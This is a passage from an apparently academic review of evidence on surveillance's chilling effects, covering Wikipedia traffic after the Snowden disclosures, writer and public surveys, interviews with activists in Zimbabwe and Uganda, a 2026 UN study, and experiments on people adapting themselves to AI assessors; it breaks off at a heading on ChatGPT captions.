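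Press accounts of the study reported two different measures of the fall, 20 per cent and nearly 30 per cent. The lower figure compares the articles' average monthly views, which fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them. Penney puts this fall at about 19.5 per cent, although his averages give 19. The higher figure is the sudden drop, β₂, which is how far views fell below the level that the earlier trend predicted. In the published paper this is 995,085 views, or over 30 per cent of the total for May 2013. Penney posted the paper in April 2016, when the press took it up, and revised it that September, which may be why the newspapers' figure is slightly lower.

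These figures are distorted by the article on Hamas, which had about 72,000 views in an ordinary month but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. When Penney reran the analysis without it, the sudden drop shrank to just under 25 per cent, but the trend reversed. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by 41,421 a month before June 2013, and afterwards they fell by 26,092 a month. With the Hamas article included, the change in trend was not statistically significant.

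The case for a lasting chill therefore depends on leaving out one article. Penney had a good reason to leave it out and reported the results both ways. He suggests that curiosity about the wars overrode readers' fear of surveillance, or that the wars brought in people who had never worried about it. But other news also affects how much people read about terrorism, and his equation has no term for it. In April 2013, two months before the disclosures, bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people. If the attack sent readers to the articles on terrorism and home-made explosives, it steepened the trend before June and made the later drop look larger than it was.

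### How much of the fall was fear?

To address alternative explanations, Penney looked at articles that surveillance should not have affected. He narrowed the terrorism group to the 30 articles with the highest sensitivity ratings and compared it with three other groups. He used the same government document to choose articles on domestic security agencies for one group and on infrastructure for another. The third group was Wikipedia's most popular articles. The table gives his results, with the trends after June 2013 and the percentage for the popular articles calculated from his coefficients.

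| Articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | +47,000 | +12,000 |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| 30 on terrorism, rated most sensitive | 26% | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,000 | −9,000 |
| 26 most popular | 7% | −48,000 | +129,000 |
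| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

Views of the whole English Wikipedia fell by 15 per cent that June, and hardly anyone would attribute that to fear of the NSA. Penney subtracts this from the drop for the terrorism articles, which leaves about 10 percentage points. He notes that this is twice the fall that Marthews and Tucker found on Google. But the infrastructure articles lost only 2 per cent in the same month, so the estimated chilling effect depends on the comparison. For the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles, it is 24 points against the infrastructure articles, 11 against Wikipedia as a whole and 7 against the domestic security articles.

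The domestic security articles are the closest match in subject, but their results are unstable. With all 25 articles included, the drop was under 3 per cent, but the model fitted the data badly. When Penney removed the articles on the United Nations and the FBI because their traffic was extreme in some months, the drop became 19 per cent. He describes this drop as statistically insignificant in the text, but his table marks it as significant (p = 0.010). After he corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the drop was 7 per cent for the security articles and 25 per cent for the terrorism articles.

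This corrected result is the paper's best evidence for a chilling effect. But Penney ran a separate regression for each group and did not report a test of the difference between them. If the two estimates are independent, his standard errors imply a standard error of about 12 points for the 18-point gap, which is too large to rule out chance.

If fear drove readers away, the riskier articles should have lost a larger share of their readers. Penney did not check this, but his figures make it possible. The 47 articles together lost 693,617 views at once, including 225,867 from the 30 most sensitive ones. The other 17 must have lost about 468,000, or roughly 23 per cent of their traffic, compared with 26 per cent for the sensitive ones. Apart from ammonium nitrate, which Penney had set aside because of a spike in its traffic, these 17 are the articles that raters considered least sensitive,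 including Iraq, Nigeria, pirates, nationalism and fundamentalism. Readers had little reason to think that looking up Nigeria would put them under suspicion, so much of the June drop probably had another cause.

The time of year might explain the drop in views. Schools and universities in much of the English-speaking world break up around June, and several of the less sensitive articles cover subjects that students look up for coursework. The equation doesn't adjust for the time of year, and the data include only one June before the disclosures. However, a holiday dip should reverse in the autumn, whereas views of the 47 articles drifted down until the study ended in August 2014.

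*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praises Penney's care over method but points out that he counted only desktop views of the terrorism articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so they still included readers who had switched to phones, while the terrorism figures did not. The decline in the terrorism articles therefore can't be fairly compared with Wikipedia's overall growth. The switch to phones should also have affected desktop views of the comparison articles, but those did not show the same reversal, so it may explain only part of the decline.

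Penney concedes that his data end in August 2014 and do not show which country readers were in or whether people who stopped opening these articles read the same material elsewhere. He still considers the effect substantial and possibly permanent, and he told reporters that deterring people from learning about terrorism was "a real threat to proper democratic debate". The Intercept (2016) made the stronger claim that studies like his had "demonstrated how mass surveillance crushes free expression and free thought". A drop shared by the articles on Nigeria and pirates can't support a claim that strong. The figures are compatible with anything from no chill to one of several per cent on the most sensitive subjects.

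### Did people protect their privacy?

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) tracked American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014 to see whether they became more interested in privacy or did more to protect it. The study used the three weeks before 6 June as a baseline and compared them with the six weeks and the thirty weeks after that date. Its data included Bing searches, visits to web pages about surveillance, and the use of software that conceals what people do online.

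Most of the changes were small and brief. In the week after the first stories, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent, but returned to their old level or below it by the second week. Tor, a free system that hides users' location and browsing by passing their traffic through several relays, had up to 10 per cent more American users, but only in the third to fifth weeks, a gain of at most 15,000 people. The share of Internet Explorer users who opened the browser's privacy settings rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, though Preibusch could not see whether they changed anything there.

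Snowden attracted more lasting attention than the surveillance did, but searches for his name peaked at about 0.4 per cent of Bing's volume, while searches about the birth of Prince George that July exceeded 2 per cent. The press remained interested, and thirty weeks after the first stories, the share of new web documents that mentioned Snowden was 18 times what it had been on 6 June.

Penney objects that relying on Bing may have biased Preibusch's results and that the data end too early to show how long any effect lasted. Preibusch acknowledges the possible bias but cites evidence that Bing appeals more to people who care about privacy, so his figures should overstate the public's reaction. Penney's criticism of the end date is fair, but it applies equally to Marthews and Tucker, whose data stop in December 2013. Of the three studies, only Penney's covers a full year after the disclosures,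 so no other study here supports the claim of a long-term chill.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Preibusch measured whether people looked for information about privacy and took steps to protect it, which takes effort and some technical knowledge. The other two studies measured whether people avoided risky subjects, which takes no effort. Preibusch did not test whether Bing users stopped searching for "car bomb". A small minority may well have become more careful about what they typed while almost nobody installed Tor. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 17 per cent of the Americans who knew about the programmes said they had changed their use of search engines at least somewhat.

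The difference in duration is harder to explain. If people avoid a subject because surveillance is on their minds, they should stop avoiding it as their interest in surveillance fades. Preibusch's evidence suggests that this interest faded within weeks, but the decline Penney measured continued for 14 months. Avoidance could become a habit and outlast the fear, but a habit alone would keep readership low without reducing it further each month. A gradual move from desktop computers to phones fits a steady decline better.

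Preibusch's data also help to judge displacement. People who worried about Google could have moved their searches to another search engine, which would lower Google's figures even if people searched just as much. DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, attributed a rise in its daily queries to the PRISM stories, although it did not publish its number of users. Displacement matters less for Wikipedia, which counts a visit whichever search engine led to the article, even if the reader arrives through Tor.

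### Other disclosures, and monitoring by AI

Researchers had a similar opportunity in March 2012, when Google began to combine the data it held on each user across its services. Over the next month or two, searches in the United States for sensitive subjects such as abortion, bankruptcy and HIV fell by an estimated 3 to 7 per cent relative to popular terms such as "weather". Health searches fell most. People in states with many privacy laws reacted no differently from people in states with few. The estimate comes from Google Trends and shares the weaknesses of that index.

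This fall is close to the 5 per cent that Marthews and Tucker reported, although no government was involved. Solove's account would predict this, since it covers companies too. Another explanation is that comparisons between groups of search terms often move by a few per cent for reasons unrelated to privacy. Researchers could test this by running the same analysis on dozens of ordinary dates and counting how often a fall of that size appears.

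By 2017 Tucker considered the matter settled. In the handbook chapter *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker and Marthews described a "meaningful chilling effect" on searches and Wikipedia use, and argued that politicians could move on to deciding what to do about it. It is reasonable to conclude that there was some effect on Google searches, though Lumley's objection still stands. The same conclusion is premature for Wikipedia, and neither dataset gives a reliable estimate of how large the effect was or how long it lasted.

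The disclosures were partly about algorithmic monitoring. According to a lawsuit quoted by Penney, which Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA, the agency's systems scanned international messages for tens of thousands of search terms, something only software could do. But the public learned about the software and the agency behind it at the same time, so researchers cannot tell from a drop in page views whether readers feared the automated scan, the analyst who might read its results, or the government's power to act on them. Employers and chatbot companies that use AI to review messages have different powers from the NSA, so the percentages from 2013 do not apply to people who hear about that monitoring.

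These estimates could be too low for AI surveillance. In the same chapter, Tucker and her co-author explain why people might react less to mass digital surveillance than to older methods. A driver who sees a police car at the roadside may think the police are interested in him, whereas a programme that collects everyone's data is not a sign of interest in anyone in particular. An AI system that reads every message and gives each sender a risk score would cover as many people as mass collection does, but with something closer to individual attention. If Penney is right that people react more when they think they are a target, they should react more strongly to such a system than they did to PRISM.

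The same design could test this if a company or agency disclosed that an AI system had been reviewing people's messages for some time. It would need several years of earlier data to account for seasonal changes, a list of sensitive subjects fixed before the researchers saw the results, and a record that covers every device. Even then, it would estimate only the effect of the disclosure. Tucker pointed out in her letter to Wittes that well-informed users may have allowed for the possibility of surveillance before June 2013. The data would show no change for anyone who had already stopped searching for sensitive subjects. Many people now assume that software reads what they type, so a disclosure about AI might produce hardly any drop even if the monitoring had already stopped them from writing a good deal.

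## Surveys and interviews on self-censorship

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people why they avoided an article, whereas web traffic only shows that fewer people opened it. They can also ask about behaviour that leaves no record, such as deciding not to make a phone call. However, they have to rely on what people say about themselves, and the people most willing to talk may be unusual.

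### Writers and the American public after 2013

In October 2013, four months after the first Snowden stories, the writers' association PEN American Center asked American writers how government surveillance had affected them. In its report, *Chilling Effects: NSA Surveillance Drives U.S. Writers to Self-Censor* (2013), 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic, and another 11 per cent had seriously considered it. The survey also found that 24 per cent had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 28 per cent had cut back on social media or avoided it. Only 3 per cent had declined a chance to meet someone the government might consider a security threat.

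The subjects the writers avoided included the Middle East, drug policy, mass incarceration and criticism of the government. One writer had considered a book about American preparations for nuclear war during the Cold War, but dropped the idea after reading about the NSA, worried about how it would look to google "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters". Such research is lawful, so the example fits Solove's account, in which people fear that others will misread them, better than Schauer's, in which they fear prosecution. Another writer still wrote about anything but had stopped arguing over the phone with a "very right-wing friend", a change that a count of the writer's publications would have missed. A political cartoonist recalled being inspired by the belief that the Nixon administration was watching, but thought the new surveillance was far more serious.

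The results come from 528 online interviews with PEN members, according to the blog post *Chills* (2014). PEN had about 3,800 members, so the sample was roughly one in seven, and writers who worried about surveillance had more reason to take part. The 16 per cent who had avoided a topic are about 84 people. If no other member had done the same, the share of the whole membership would be 2 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, and the survey may also understate avoidance. One writer admitted to feeling "somewhat nervous" about answering it, and more nervous colleagues may have declined.

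PEN's members also differ from other Americans. Two thirds of them disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data, compared with 44 per cent of the general public. PEN America (2015) later surveyed writers in other countries and concluded that surveillance leads them to censor themselves too, including in countries that the American watchdog Freedom House classifies as free. Because this survey also covered writers, it doesn't make the results more representative of people in other occupations.

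The Pew survey mentioned earlier (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, 2015) is a better guide to the general public. The polling firm GfK invited 1,537 people from its nationally representative panel to answer a series of questionnaires. Of these, 935 replied, 607 joined and 475 completed the questionnaire on surveillance in the winter of 2014–15. The margin of error of 5.6 percentage points accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for any difference between the 475 and the two thirds who refused or dropped out.

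Among respondents who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 34 per cent said they had taken at least one step to hide or shield information from the government. MediaPost's *NSA Surveillance Spurs Americans To Delete Apps, Curb Email Use* reports, from the same survey, that 11 per cent said they avoided typing certain terms into search engines. The table compares the closest answers from the two surveys.

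| Reported change | PEN writers, October 2013 | Adults aware of the programmes, winter 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Using social media less | 28% | 15% |
| Avoiding certain topics or terms in communications | 24% | 13% |
| Avoiding certain searches | 16% | 11% |

The writers reported each change about one and a half to two times as often. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different wording and took place more than a year apart, but it is a good reason not to treat PEN's figures as representative of the public.

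Pew's figures may also include behaviour that had little to do with the NSA. Among the examples Pew gives of hiding information from the government, the most common was changing privacy settings on social media, which 17 per cent had done. This hides posts from strangers, but not from an agency that obtains its data from the company. Some respondents may not have known that. Others may have been thinking of hackers, since Americans were also hearing about large thefts of consumer data at the time. Neither survey has a baseline, because nobody had asked the same people about their habits before June 2013, so the results depend on how well people remember their old behaviour and how accurately they explain the change.

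People who had heard more about the surveillance programmes were more likely to report changing their behaviour. Pew found that 38 per cent of those who had heard a lot about the programmes had changed their use of email, search engines, social media or phones at least somewhat, compared with 25 per cent of everyone who had heard of them. Based on the sizes of the two groups, the rate among those who had heard only a little was about 18 per cent. Penney found a similar pattern in his survey, which he described in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). The pattern could arise because learning about surveillance makes people cautious, or because cautious people read more about it.

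Penney asked people how they would react to hypothetical events. Seventy-five per cent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they received a personal legal threat over something they had posted. Every form of self-censorship in the PEN and Pew results was much less common. A legal threat is more alarming than a news story, but part of the difference may be that people predict more caution than they exercise.

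One of Pew's results bears on the conformity account. Although 57 per cent of respondents thought it unacceptable for the government to monitor American citizens, 65 per cent accepted the monitoring of people who search for words such as "explosives" and "automatic weapons". Anyone who searched for such words could therefore expect suspicion from other members of the public as well as from the NSA.

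### Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda

Most of Pew's respondents had no particular reason to think the government was interested in them. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on 32 interviews in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe with people who did. Most were opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders or civil society leaders who had experienced direct state surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewers asked about specific incidents and what people did differently afterwards, then looked for recurring themes. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) analyses 12 Zimbabwean interviews in more detail, including one with a state security agent who explained how the monitoring worked. The two articles share many quotations, so they should count as one body of evidence.

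Few of the interviewees had stopped speaking in public altogether. A Ugandan had toned down their criticism on television because the station owners were afraid, and said, "now I have to talk in parables". A prominent Zimbabwean estimated that about a third of their tweets came from other people, including some in government and business, who were afraid to raise a subject themselves. This is displacement, since the opinion still reaches the public under a safer name. Counting the people willing to speak would therefore overestimate how much the public had lost, although a count of tweets alone would miss the fear. Other losses were complete, as when artists in Zimbabwe turned down well-paid work because it might have brought them into conflict with the authorities.

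Surveillance also changed whom people were willing to meet. A Ugandan interviewee said that embassies kept meetings to a minimum because they thought contact put them at risk. In Zimbabwe, an activist who had survived a well-publicised abduction found that companies no longer wanted to work with the activist's organisation, and several women's groups kept their distance.

The loss of trust went further in private life. One Zimbabwean woman had a relationship with a man who never let her see his identity documents. Before a demonstration, he phoned to ask whether she was going. She told him she was busy at home, but she went and saw him there. She said that afterwards she would leave evenings out without saying goodbye to her friends because she felt someone was always watching. Her fellow activists replaced large demonstrations with small ones among people they trusted, which made it harder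 for informers to get in but also kept out new supporters.

Neither article reports how many interviewees described each change. Readers cannot count them from the quotations, because the same remark about fear appears under different participant numbers in the two articles.

Stevens and colleagues found participants in Zimbabwe through local human rights networks. Several people declined or never replied, which led the researchers to comment that research on the subject is itself "to an extent, chilled". The sample leaves out citizens who have never thought about surveillance, and including them would make the average effect smaller. It probably also leaves out activists who became too frightened to stay in politics or to talk to researchers, and including them would make the effect larger.

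Very little of the monitoring that interviewees described was algorithmic. Labour is cheap in Zimbabwe, so the state can have informants join WhatsApp groups and take screenshots, which gets around the app's encryption without technical skill. Police arrested one interviewee's uncle after someone in a group of supposed friends reported him for sharing a fake prayer about the former president. When another interviewee went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, officers questioned her about her social media posts instead.

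Interviewees feared torture and forced disappearance as well as exposure. They knew of such cases, and some had been through them. The activist who had survived abduction reported that comments on the organisation's online pages had fallen significantly since the abduction. The abduction itself could have frightened people away, even if they had never thought about who was monitoring the comments.

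It may be impossible to separate the effect of surveillance on self-censorship from the effect of violence. In Schauer's terms, monitoring raises the probability of punishment and violence raises its severity, so each makes the other more frightening. The same software should therefore lead far fewer people to censor themselves in a country where the worst consequence is an awkward conversation with an official.

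Murray and colleagues do not regard the repressive setting as a limitation. They argue that a chilling effect comes from fear of the consequences, whatever the technology, and they cite similar accounts from Britain and the United States. In one British study, landowners who had let anti-fracking protesters camp on their land withdrew their support after the police contacted them. Murray and colleagues accept that the strength of the effect will vary with the political context. Their interviews can therefore help researchers identify what kinds of change to look for elsewhere, but not estimate how common those changes will be.

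### The 2026 global study

Fussey and Murray then worked with Gina Romero, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, on a much wider study called *Pushed into the Shadows*. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, they collected testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all of them targets of some form of digital surveillance. Ghosh's *On the State's Radar* (2026) also lists public defenders among those consulted. The study is the basis for report A/HRC/62/45, which Romero presented to the UN Human Rights Council on 23 June 2026. She had also invited written submissions for the report, and received Amnesty International's *Impact of digital and AI-assisted surveillance on assembly and association rights* (2026) among others.

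Because the participants have a history of being surveilled, they can describe what surveillance does to its targets, but they don't represent other people. The study averaged fewer than two participants per country, too few to compare countries or to estimate how common a response is in any of them. It can still show that people under very different governments describe similar changes.

Many of these changes concern organisations. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes groups that removed critical vocabulary from their publications and donor reports, or presented human rights work as neutral "aid". Organisers also softened demonstrations to avoid repercussions. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) reports that some groups deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. Others withdrew from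 social media, which made them harder for donors to find when the sector was short of money. *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (Romero, 2026) describes groups that pay salaries in cryptocurrency, travel to sensitive meetings in person, and separate their projects so that suspicion of one does not damage the rest.

Some of these groups presumably do the same work under a different description. Others spend less time on it because security takes up their budget, or stop altogether. A reader cannot tell which has happened from the disappearance of the words "human rights" from an annual report alone.

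Romero's strongest causal claim, in *Digital surveillance is breaking activist mental health* (2026), is that activists suffer depression, burnout and post-traumatic stress "directly caused by state-backed digital surveillance". She describes activists who check their phones anxiously, read meaning into ordinary glitches, and stop texting colleagues whose phones are infected with spyware for fear of being monitored themselves. The distress is easy to believe, but testimony from people who were already targets cannot isolate its cause. Romero says physical intimidation regularly accompanies the monitoring, including break-ins and anonymous calls from people who know where an activist has been. That intimidation could cause post-traumatic stress even without spyware.

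### Single tools or the whole system

The global study's main theoretical claim is that people respond to surveillance as an "ecosystem". A protester may know of facial recognition cameras in the square, spyware on a journalist's phone and an informer in a chat group. According to the study, she sees them as parts of one system that the authorities can use against her, although an engineer would call them three separate systems and a court would probably examine each in a separate case.

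Agencies can combine data from different sources, keep it for years and use AI to infer political views or personal relationships from it. Most of this happens out of sight, so a protester cannot tell which tool, if any, is recording her, and has to judge how much the state could find out in total.

If the claim is right, banning one tool may do little to reduce people's fear while the others remain. A study that compared protest before and after a city bought facial recognition might find no effect even if surveillance as a whole was keeping people at home. Romero therefore wants governments and companies to assess the combined effect of their systems instead of looking for harm from each one separately.

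Yet some of the study's own evidence shows people responding to particular tools. Participants switched to encrypted channels and virtual private networks, which makes sense only if they thought some channels were safer than others. Computer Weekly reports that in Chile and Brazil, people in communities under drone surveillance took shelter indoors when they heard drones circling. People may fear the state as a whole but choose their precautions according to the tool it is using. That would reconcile the two findings, but it would also mean that researchers can study single tools after all, at least by looking at precautions.

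Murray, Fussey and their colleagues had already argued in 2023 that separating the effects of one surveillance technique from the rest was "untenable". The global study found the same view among 152 people who had been targets of surveillance, which broadens the evidence but does not independently test the claim. A better test would be to measure protest attendance in a place that abandoned a well-known surveillance tool and kept everything else. If people respond to surveillance as a whole, attendance should hardly change.

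### Social media screening in the United States

Romero became interested in the subject partly because universities were using surveillance to curtail student organising, especially pro-Palestinian protest. The US government's treatment of foreign students and academics involved in the same movement has produced sworn evidence. In 2025 the State Department began revoking visas over pro-Palestinian activity, and news reports said it was using AI to help search social media for people to investigate.

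In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a suit brought by university teachers' associations, foreign academics testified at trial that they had stayed away from protests, cancelled travel or held back writing. In September 2025 Judge William Young, of the federal district court in Boston, found that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech, and that the policy had chilled others. Cross-examination makes the academics' testimony stronger evidence than an anonymous questionnaire. But they were reacting above all to arrests. Immigration agents had detained Rümeysa Öztürk on the street near her home after she, a doctoral student, had co-written an article in a student newspaper. Her case would have frightened other foreign students whether software or a person had found the article.

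A suit that three trade unions filed in October 2025 deals more directly with automated screening. The unions object to the government's monitoring of what visa holders and permanent residents post online, and they cite surveys in which members said they had changed their online behaviour because of it. These surveys have the same weakness as PEN's, because the organisation asking the question opposes the programme and its members may know that. They are still useful for showing that particular people changed their conduct, but less useful for estimating how many foreign residents did so or how much of the change would have happened without the AI. However, *Clapper* held that precautions against merely possible monitoring do not give people grounds to sue.

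### How to find evidence of silence

Researchers who rely on testimony have a serious answer to these objections. Murray and colleagues quote Solove, who wrote that it is "impossible to determine with certainty what people would have said or done" without the surveillance. He argues that anyone could establish a chill if courts accepted every claim of one, but that courts demanding hard evidence would often be asking for something nobody can produce. Stevens and colleagues see no reason to treat a chilling effect differently from psychological trauma, which judges accept as real without statistical proof.

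Their solution is to look for patterns. One activist's story may be mistaken or self-serving, but it becomes more credible when dozens of people in two countries independently describe the same loss of trust. This guards against individual fabrication better than against shared bias. Activists read the same reports, belong to overlapping networks and have similar reasons to blame the state, so they could agree and still overstate the effects of surveillance.

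Stevens and colleagues also point out that Zimbabwean officials deliberately try to frighten people. One minister announced that a government "cyber-team" was constantly monitoring social media. Stevens and colleagues call this strategy "undeniable evidence" that chilling effects exist. It is good evidence that officials believe in chilling effects, but governments can be wrong about what works, and boasting about monitoring takes little effort.

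Some self-censorship does leave records, however, and the global study describes several examples. Copies of deleted websites may survive in public web archives. Researchers could compare a group's reports to donors before and after it learned of the surveillance, and count how often they mention torture or elections. They could also check the group's accounts for security spending, and its membership lists for signs that it had stopped recruiting strangers. Most of these records date from before anyone asked the group about surveillance, so they would provide the baseline that the interviews lack.

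## Randomised experiments on being watched or judged

PEN had no earlier answers to compare with its members' later ones, and the Snowden stories reached almost everyone at once. An experimenter can create the missing comparison by randomly choosing who is told about the monitoring. If the groups are large enough, they differ on average only in what they were told, so the announcement must have caused any difference in their later behaviour. However, most of these announcements concern a short online task that pays a few dollars, so people who ignore them have little to lose.

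### Reminders of surveillance

An early experiment, in January 2015, showed 255 American adults an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on the Islamic State group. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write a post of their own. For 121 of them, the questionnaire repeated a notice three times saying that the NSA monitors what individual citizens do online.

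The notice did not change people's willingness to speak, either overall or among those who thought most Americans disagreed with them. An effect appeared only when the analysis also took into account whether people thought the surveillance was justified. Among those who did, the notice made people who felt outnumbered less willing to speak. People who approve of surveillance have little reason to fear it, so their silence looks more like conformity than fear of punishment. But the study had 255 participants, and dividing them in three ways leaves few in each group. Participants also read the notice before they said whether the surveillance was justified, so it may have changed their answers.

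In a later experiment with 540 Americans, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff altered a website's privacy policy so that it mentioned either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both aroused negative feelings, but only the mention of cookies had a chilling effect on political expression. Telling people that the cookies served national security reduced some of their fear but not the chilling effect. Fear and anger therefore cannot be the whole cause. In an article for The Conversation, Stoycheff added that cookie notices reduced people's stated desire to search for information and to go against the status quo, but the experiment did not track what they did.

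Researchers have also tested how people react to data collection by advertisers. *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* (2024) reports an experiment with 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The chilling effects came mostly from watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in a broadcast so that a phone can register what its owner is watching. They were also more common among Americans than among the Dutch. *Consumer differences in chilling effects* reports two experiments in which people who worried about privacy intended to change their behaviour more, and people who liked personalised advertising intended to change it less. Researchers cannot randomly assign nationality or attitudes like these, so the group differences are only correlations, even though they come from experiments.

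*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test of reminders, followed 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users for six weeks in the autumn of 2023. On 19 occasions, each participant received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70 per cent chance that both would mention the tracking of personal data. For example, one participant might read about new abortion bans in American states, while another read about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants thought the study was about online news.

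After reading an article about tracking, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of searching for information and pasting in a link to what they found were 13 per cent lower, and their odds of answering a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, were 23 per cent lower. The last two results are more convincing because participants had to do something or refuse to. Women, older people and the less educated were less comfortable than others with searching and sharing opinions, whichever article they read, but there was no consistent sign that the articles about tracking affected them more. Reactions varied, and a few people apparently became slightly more willing to share opinions.

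It is less certain that a feeling of being watched caused these changes. The articles about tracking raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. The paired articles also differed in more than the mention of tracking. A story about women who fear that their own phones could incriminate them is more alarming than one about a new law, and participants may have been reacting to that difference. Festic and colleagues also excluded two of the 19 topics, online grooming and household electricity, after finding that the tracking articles on those topics had not made people feel more watched.

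The experiment may underestimate how much being watched makes people hold back in everyday life. In focus groups afterwards, some participants said they had held back less in the study than they normally do because they trusted the university. All the participants also already lived with tracking, so the experiment, like every other of this kind, measured only the effect of one more reminder. In an Austrian experiment with 500 students, most of them women, teaching them about privacy and data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour.

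### Presenting oneself to an AI

These reminders don't show whether people object to the software or to the humans who might read what it collects. Goergen and colleagues directly compare assessment by an AI with assessment by a human. Their Upwork advertisements for an event planner were the pilot for twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of them from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

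The pilot is the most realistic of the twelve and the hardest to interpret. The difference between the groups was a quarter of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.49. The researchers invited 1,861 freelancers in alternating batches and only 354 applied, so people who dislike AI assessment may have stayed away from one of the advertisements. On the application form, the researchers also asked freelancers to describe themselves "to convince" the AI tool or the recruiter, which came close to asking them to adapt.

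Study 1 assigned people at random. Its 513 participants imagined applying to a fictitious college, where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They learned nothing about the task itself. On scales from 1 to 7, those who expected the AI said they would work more analytically (6.00 compared with 5.59) and less intuitively (4.20 compared with 4.82). Researchers usually express such differences as

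d = (mean under AI − mean under human) / standard deviation

which gives 0.44 for the analytical scale and −0.43 for the intuitive one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that a random person from the AI group gives a more analytical answer than a random person from the human group about 62 per cent of the time. With no effect it would be 50 per cent.

Four replications produced small to moderate effects, between 0.22 and 0.72, and a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity produced one of 0.30. De Bellis described the effects in much stronger terms in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), saying that people become what they think AI wants to see and that "our humanity is lost" in the process.

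Study 3 included a group that described how they approach tasks, with no mention of an assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adapted to human assessors too, but more than twice as much to the AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth. These answers are a useful baseline, but they are self-descriptions, and the study did not observe how anyone worked.

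At least four days later, participants answered the same questions again, some with a different kind of assessor. Those who had both kinds averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. Goergen and colleagues then supposed that an employer wanted only people who scored above 6. They found that 27 per cent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns.

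The 27 per cent figure is an illustration, since no employer used this cutoff. It is high partly because many people score close to 6, so a small shift takes many of them past it. Some people would also cross the cutoff by chance, because few give exactly the same answers twice. The share who crossed it among participants with the same assessor both times could show how often this happens, and only the excess over that share would be due to the AI.

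In Study 4, 1,789 participants trying to qualify for a real research pool ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the words described them. Because they had to rank the attributes instead of rating themselves on each, they could not claim to be good at everything. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26. A lower total means a more analytical self-description, and 18 favours neither kind. The median was 18 for people who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. This shift is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

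Goergen and colleagues propose that people answer differently because of what they believe AI values. In Study 1, participants thought the AI would put more emphasis on analytical qualities than a human would (5.79 compared with 4.19 on a seven-point scale). Statistically, this belief accounts for about three quarters of the difference in their analytical answers. The researchers did not assign the belief at random, so it could be a by-product of something else.

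Two further studies therefore tried to change people's expectations about the algorithm. In Study 5a, some participants first wrote down why their expectations might be wrong. They then ranked the analytical attributes no higher than people who expected a human assessor did. In Study 5b, the instructions called it a "misjudgment" to think that an algorithm cannot process emotion and intuition, and asked participants to give a reason why it might focus on these qualities. These participants presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human did.

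Both results support the explanation, but neither is conclusive. Roughly a fifth of the people who had to write something dropped out, compared with 3 or 4 per cent of the others, so those who remained may have been unusually cooperative. In a pretest, the exercise in Study 5a closed only about half of the gap in beliefs, yet it closed the whole gap in behaviour, so it may have worked partly in some other way. Study 5b comes close to telling people what the assessor wants. It is good evidence that people follow such hints, which is strategic adaptation, but it doesn't show how much of the original effect the belief explains.

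Many employers let an AI screen applicants and leave the final decision to a person. Study 6 tested this arrangement with 2,330 participants. Involving a human reduced the effect but did not remove it. The median total for the analytical attributes was 18 under the AI alone, 19 under the combination and 20 under a human alone.

AI assessment may also change who applies. In field experiments on technology recruitment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that the gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed when an AI was to assess the applicants. Their survey evidence suggested that women expected less bias from the AI. An employer who sees only the finished applications cannot tell whether different people applied or the same people described themselves differently.

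### Writing captions for ChatGPT

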